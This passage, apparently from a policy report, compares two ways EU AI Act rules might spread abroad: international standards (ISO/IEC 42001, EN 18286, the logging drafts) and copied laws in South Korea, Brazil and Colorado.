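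The international draft makes one important change to what "presenting a risk" means. The Act defines the phrase in another article, whereas under the draft a system presents a risk "according to the risk management process", meaning the company's own process. The draft gives two examples of standards for that process, SC 42's ISO/IEC 23894 and JTC 21's prEN 18228. A company that used the European standard would look for possible harm to people's health, safety and rights, but one that used another standard might look for something else, so their logs could differ even though both followed the same clause.

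This loss is hard to avoid. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the guidelines of both the international and the European standards bodies keep legal compliance out of standards to avoid creating trade barriers. Harmonised standards address this with Annex ZA. An international standard has no equivalent annex for the Act, so its drafters can include a European duty only by restating it without the law it came from.

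Some duties are easier to carry into international standards than others. A requirement to record the time of each event means the same thing in any country, but a requirement to protect fundamental rights depends on which rights are meant, and in the AI Act these come from the EU Charter and other European law. Lewis and colleagues found that standards bodies confined such matters to technical reports, which impose no requirements. The European standard EN 18286 has since set explicit requirements on fundamental rights, but ISO/IEC 22443, SC 42's main project on ethical and societal concerns, is still only guidance.

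### Should JTC 21 have waited for SC 42?

The committees had begun to diverge before the dispute over speeding up the European work. In September 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that SC 42 turned down the parallel development of two key standards in October 2025, after CEN and CENELEC adopted their emergency measures. The United States and others opposed CEN leading the work.

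Peter F. Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that many critics wanted the European work to pause until it was clear how harmonised standards would fit with SC 42's. He thinks the Commission should first have checked which international standards already met each legal requirement, then ordered new ones only for the gaps. He warns that companies now face diverging benchmarks. He also relays the complaint that it is unfair for European countries to vote in both committees when standards bodies elsewhere have no vote on European standards that affect their industries.

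The complaint about fairness is a good one, because the observers Japan and Canada sent to JTC 21's November 2025 meeting can't vote down a draft. But Brown goes too far in claiming that the European bodies abandoned consensus. Even under the emergency measures, drafts still went to the working groups for comment and to the enquiry for a vote.

The reply to Brown's main argument is that the Commission checked the most obvious candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, and found that it did not meet the Act. JTC 21 could in principle have adopted it with amendments, but the amendments would have had to replace the definition of risk on which much of the standard depends. Waiting for SC 42 to write a standard closer to the Act would have lengthened a delay that was already holding up the law, and countries without such a law might not have agreed to the result.

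Bisconti and Galisai take a middle position, recommending that European standards import or refer to international clauses where possible and use precise European text where the Act has no international counterpart. The logging standards largely follow this approach. The break of October 2025 was only partial, since the joint vote on ISO/IEC 24970 opened three weeks after Bertuzzi's report and the committees were still working together on a taxonomy of AI methods and on ways to evaluate language systems.

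### The direction of travel so far

More content has moved from the international committee to the European one than in the other direction. Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in full, though this has no legal effect under the AI Act. The European logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for much of its technical content, and EN 18286 takes many of its definitions from ISO.

The best evidence of influence in the other direction, from Europe to the international committees, is in the draft of ISO/IEC 24970. It has a logging clause that resembles Article 12 and mentions prEN 18228 as one risk management standard that a company could use. A company would be free to ignore prEN 18228, but the logging clause is a requirement, which makes it a stronger example of European influence than the spread of the phrase "trustworthy AI". If the clause stays in the published standard, a company outside the EU that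 follows ISO/IEC 24970 will have to keep records for some of the same purposes as the Act, but its own risk management process will determine what counts as a risk.

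## Countries and companies outside the EU: standards compared with copied laws

Legislatures outside the EU have so far produced few working laws that copy EU rules. South Korea has one in force, Brazil has a bill pending in its lower house, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. Standards spread more easily, and ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted well beyond Europe. But it contains little EU law, so its adoption abroad is weak evidence that EU requirements are spreading.

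### What South Korea, Brazil and Colorado took from the EU

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that another government might adopt EU-style AI rules because it thinks the rules are good, wants to avoid friction in trade with the EU, or has local companies that already comply. They thought copying was more likely in China than in the United States. But Almada finds that China has so far largely followed its own path, and one of the first close copies came from a US state.

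South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU Act, it requires risk management, human oversight and documentation for AI used in a list of sensitive fields, including hiring and lending, but it bans no uses. Almada writes that it and Japan's AI bill focus on innovation and avoid the EU's stricter requirements, although people sometimes describe both as influenced by the EU.

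The penalties differ even more than the duties. The EU can fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses of AI. For most other breaches, the limit is €15 million or 3 per cent (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). The Korean law, as enacted, caps fines at 30 million won (roughly €20,000), which a large company could treat as a minor expense. The Korean government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

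Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, stays closer to the EU model. Almada describes its framework as inspired by the EU Act, with more emphasis on fundamental rights. The bill also has provisions that the EU Act lacks. For example, Caldero (2026) reports in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that AI developers would have to pay copyright holders. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but in June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies postponed the vote there. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that its president wanted to talk to the Senate first. The bill was still in the Chamber in early November.

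The clearest borrowing from the EU Act is in Colorado's first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It mainly regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's job, housing, credit or similar matters. It exempts systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", and some that only detect patterns in past decisions. Article 6 of the EU Act has the same two exemptions in almost the same words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two laws also define an AI system similarly, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing because the EU drew on the OECD's definition and Colorado could have done the same.

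Colorado's law also left out much of what is in the EU Act. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* notes that the Colorado law, unlike the EU Act, banned no uses of AI. It mainly addressed discrimination, not health and safety, and it required no assessment of a system before sale. It required deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to run a risk management programme, whereas the EU Act places that duty mainly on providers.

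Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, after a delay from February. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge went ahead (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May (bill history, Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), after the House passed it by 57 to 6 and the Senate gave its final approval by 34 to 1.

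Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) calls it "narrower and more operational" than the original. For an employer in Denver that uses software to rank applicants, the main differences are:

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks | No new duty of care, but existing discrimination law still applies |
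| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | Not required |
| Notice that the software is in use | Required | Required |
| After a rejection | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | A plain description of the software's role within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
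| ISO/IEC 42001 | Named twice | Not named |

The 2024 law also let many employers with fewer than 50 staff skip the risk management programme and the impact assessment.

Most of the parts that Colorado removed resembled the EU's high-risk regime. The remaining parts are closer to a consumer's right to information. The new law keeps a little of the EU's wording, but only in an exemption for some "narrow procedural tasks".

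Enforcement of the new law also looks modest. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. Before suing, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. Business groups still want more time and have asked the attorney general to revisit the draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

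### How Colorado's first law used ISO/IEC 42001

The 2024 law combined both routes, since it copied parts of the EU Act and also gave an international standard a legal role.

The law first referred to ISO/IEC 42001 in requiring a deployer's risk management programme to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework. The deployer could look to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or another framework at least as strict as the law. The second reference was in a defence for companies sued by the attorney general. A company could escape liability if it had found and corrected the violation itself, for example through testing, and otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework.

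Colorado's treatment of standards was a little like the EU's presumption of conformity, but weaker, because following the standard was not enough. A company gained Colorado's presumption of reasonable care by complying with the law's own duties. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could have helped an employer defend the design of its programme, but the employer would still have had to carry out the annual impact assessment and notify applicants.

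The EU content in Colorado's law, such as the high-risk category and its exemptions, came from copying the EU Act. The standard contributed a general management system, which the European Commission had rejected as a way to meet the Act's own quality management requirement. Colorado's law is therefore not evidence that standards spread the Act's requirements abroad.

When the legislature replaced the law, ISO/IEC 42001 lost its legal role in Colorado. Companies there can still follow the standard, but the new law gives them no benefit for doing so. Voluntary use of a standard can avoid legislative politics, as supporters of the standards route hope, but a standard has legal force only as long as a legislature or regulator chooses to give it that force.

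### European standards in the seven non-EU member countries

Standards bodies in seven countries outside the EU must adopt EN 18286 unchanged because they belong to CEN and CENELEC. The countries are the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia. Their standards bodies had about six months to adopt the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, and the same period for EN 18286 would end in January 2027. It isn't clear how many have published EN 18286 so far.

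In identical adoption, a standards body adopts another body's standard word for word, which reproduces the original more accurately than a foreign legislature can when it copies a law. A British edition of EN 18286 will have the same clauses on fundamental rights as the German one, whereas Colorado's legislators chose which parts of the AI Act to adopt.

The seven bodies adopt EN 18286 because their membership requires it, so their adoption is weak evidence that EU rules appeal to other countries. All seven countries also trade closely with the EU, and Norway and Iceland already adopt much of its single-market law. Voluntary adoption by a country with no such obligation, such as Canada or Japan, would be better evidence. No such country appears to have adopted the standard yet, though it is only a few months old.

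A national standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A British company that sells hiring software in France can use EN 18286 to gain the presumption of conformity there. If it sells the same software only in Leeds, the standard has no such legal effect, and nobody will fine the company for ignoring it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 in national catalogues and on company certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 has done better with countries that could choose whether to adopt it. Australia and Japan, among others, have made it a national standard. Companies have also sought certificates, reportedly including Synthesia, a London company that makes AI-generated video.

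These countries adopted a general management system standard. SC 42 published it in 2023, before the EU Act was final, and each organisation that uses it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A Japanese company can therefore meet the standard without considering what the EU would regard as a danger to fundamental rights. Some of the practices it requires, such as assessing effects on groups and keeping records, would give the company a reasonable foundation if it later had to comply with the EU Act, but calling them EU rules would be an exaggeration.

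A certificate is also hard to interpret as evidence of the Brussels effect, because it doesn't record why the company wanted it. A customer might have asked for it, the company might expect a law like Colorado's, or it might sell in Europe and want to start preparing for the AI Act. Only the last reason has much to do with the EU, and even that company would still need something closer to EN 18286 to meet Article 17.

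Most of the countries that have so far adopted the standard with the most EU content were required to, while the standard that countries chose freely has little EU content.

### The machinery precedent

Siegmann and Anderljung use machinery safety as an example of European standards becoming international ones. EN 292, which set out general principles for designing safe machines, became ISO 12100. EN 1050, which set out principles for assessing their risks, became ISO 14121. ISO merged the two in 2010 into a new edition of ISO 12100.

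According to iTeh Standards' summary, the merged standard covers basic terms, design principles, and methods for assessing and reducing risk, and committees use it as a basis for standards on more specific subjects. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes it as particularly important among the standards that support compliance with the EU's Machinery Directive. The standard lists types of hazard and gives three steps for dealing with them. A manufacturer first tries to design the hazard out, then adds guards, and finally warns users about any remaining risk.

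A manufacturer in Korea and one in Italy can therefore use the same text. The Italian manufacturer gains a presumption of conformity, while the Korean one gains a respected method and an easier route into the EU market. This is close to what supporters of the standards route want for AI, and it meets the first two conditions of their argument, European content and adoption abroad. Adoption alone does not show whether the text made machines outside Europe safer.

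AI standards are unlikely to follow the path that machinery standards took. Europe had its machinery texts ready to offer when ISO took up the subject, but SC 42 had already published ISO/IEC 42001 before JTC 21 could offer a European alternative. Machinery also causes the same injuries in every country, while what counts as discrimination depends on local law. Colorado's 2024 law, for instance, protected military veterans and people with limited English, groups that a European committee would be unlikely to think of.

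According to an expert-group paper for the European Commission, which uses machinery as its example, experts from more countries now take part in international standards committees, and "strategic competitors" actively try to influence the results. The paper warns that international standards may become less suitable for the EU market. If that worry applies to machinery, where the EU has had decades of success, it applies at least as much to AI.

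Logging is probably the best candidate for a similar success in AI. Recording timestamps is a technical requirement, more like fitting a machine guard than judging fairness, and the draft international logging standard already has a clause that resembles the EU Act. The outcome seen in machinery seems plausible for technical duties of this kind, but much less plausible for duties that depend on European rights law.

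### Objections to the spread of EU rules

Crum doubts that the EU will set the rules for others by either route. He prefers a theory called experimentalist governance, in which governments face the same uncertain problem, try different solutions, watch each other and copy selectively. In this view, the EU AI Act is one experiment among many, and the EU and other countries will learn equally from each other.

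Crum argues that internet platforms depend on networks of users, which makes it costly to run a separate version for Europe. He thinks AI applications are more like plug-ins, which customers can swap and providers can easily adapt for different countries. If so, a company could sell hiring software with human oversight in Spain and a cheaper version without it in Mexico.

Companies can sell different versions of a product in different countries. This is a serious problem for any theory that EU rules spread through products, but less of a problem for standards on procedures. Siegmann and Anderljung listed risk management and record-keeping among the requirements that companies were especially likely to apply worldwide. A company can remove a feature from the version it sells in Mexico more easily than it can run a second risk department. Still, a shared procedure can produce different products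 if the company sets different goals for each market.

Crum also argues that the EU AI Act gives other countries little to copy, because it is mostly procedures and much of it depends on standards and guidance that do not exist yet. The exceptions are concrete rules, such as the bans on certain uses and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. He thinks other countries may well copy the bans. Colorado's 2024 law had the duty to tell people but none of the bans.

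The Act's vagueness may help the case for standards, since they are supposed to supply the missing detail. Crum would reply that CEN and CENELEC already coordinate with bodies elsewhere, so the detail will be partly international from the start. The record of the two AI committees supports him on this point, since the European committee, JTC 21, has taken more from its international counterpart, SC 42, than it has given.

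His theory fits Colorado less well. Selective copying describes the 2024 law well, since legislators combined EU categories with an American risk framework. But under experimentalist governance, governments should revise their rules based on experience, and Colorado replaced its law before anyone had experience with it.

Almada's account of resistance fits that episode better. He points out that companies that might lobby for EU-style rules can also lobby against them, if they find the rules too burdensome or can avoid them by selling different products in different markets. He also cites a presidential action by Donald Trump as a sign that the US federal government wants to push back against EU regulation that Americans see as "unfair".

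Standards attract less attention than legislation, but a government that dislikes EU policy can still object to it in a standards committee, where few voters will notice. American opposition in SC 42, for example, has already limited that committee's joint work with JTC 21.

Almada also describes friction, meaning obstacles that exist even when nobody opposes the EU. He and Anca Radu argue that the EU's limited powers over fundamental rights may leave its Act less strict than other countries' laws. A company that follows EU rules might still break local ones. For example, if Brazil passes its bill with the stronger rights provisions, a certificate for EN 18286 may not be enough to comply with the law there.

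Almada and Radu (2024), as summarised by Crum, argue that the spread of EU rules could do harm. They think the Act weakens its own aim of protecting fundamental rights by relying on product-safety law, and that it would spread this weakness if it became a global model. Product-safety law assesses how likely and how severe a harm is. This works well for an exploding battery, but less well for software that makes thousands of people slightly less likely to get an interview, because no single rejection looks severe.

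The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 partly addresses this objection, since it explicitly covers fundamental rights and the question of whether some people are disproportionately at risk. But copied laws still have one advantage, because a legislature can fix faults in the text it copies, as Brazil's is trying to do by strengthening the rights provisions. A standards body that adopts a text word for word has to accept its faults and wait for the next edition.

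The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, criticizes the spread of EU rules as coercive. This is partly right about companies, which must accept rules they had no vote on if they want European customers. It is less convincing about governments, since Colorado took what it wanted from the EU Act and later dropped most of what it had taken, and South Korea chose much lower fines. Voluntary standards are even less coercive, though a small supplier may feel it has no choice if its largest customer demands a certificate.

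### The lack of evidence on conduct

No study appears to have measured whether either route changes what companies do, let alone compared the two. Siegmann and Anderljung made their predictions before the Act became law. Crum assesses what is likely to happen and considers it too early to measure the Act's impact. Almada says that answering the question will require empirical evidence once more laws are in place.

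A fair comparison of standards and copied laws would have to look at products as well as paperwork. Researchers could measure error rates for different groups of applicants in hiring software from companies that sell in several countries, before and after each company adopts a standard or becomes subject to a copied law. They would also need data from similar companies affected by neither, because software may improve for unrelated reasons. Companies that volunteer for certification may already have been more careful, so simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would probably make the standard look more effective than it is.

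South Korea is the only one of the three places where researchers could start studying copied laws now, and the first results may understate what its law can do because there is a grace period on fines. ISO/IEC 42001 has enough users to study the effect of standards, but a positive result would show the value of a general management system, not of the EU requirements. To test the EU requirements, researchers would need companies that use EN 18286 for products they do not sell in the EU, and there may not be any yet.
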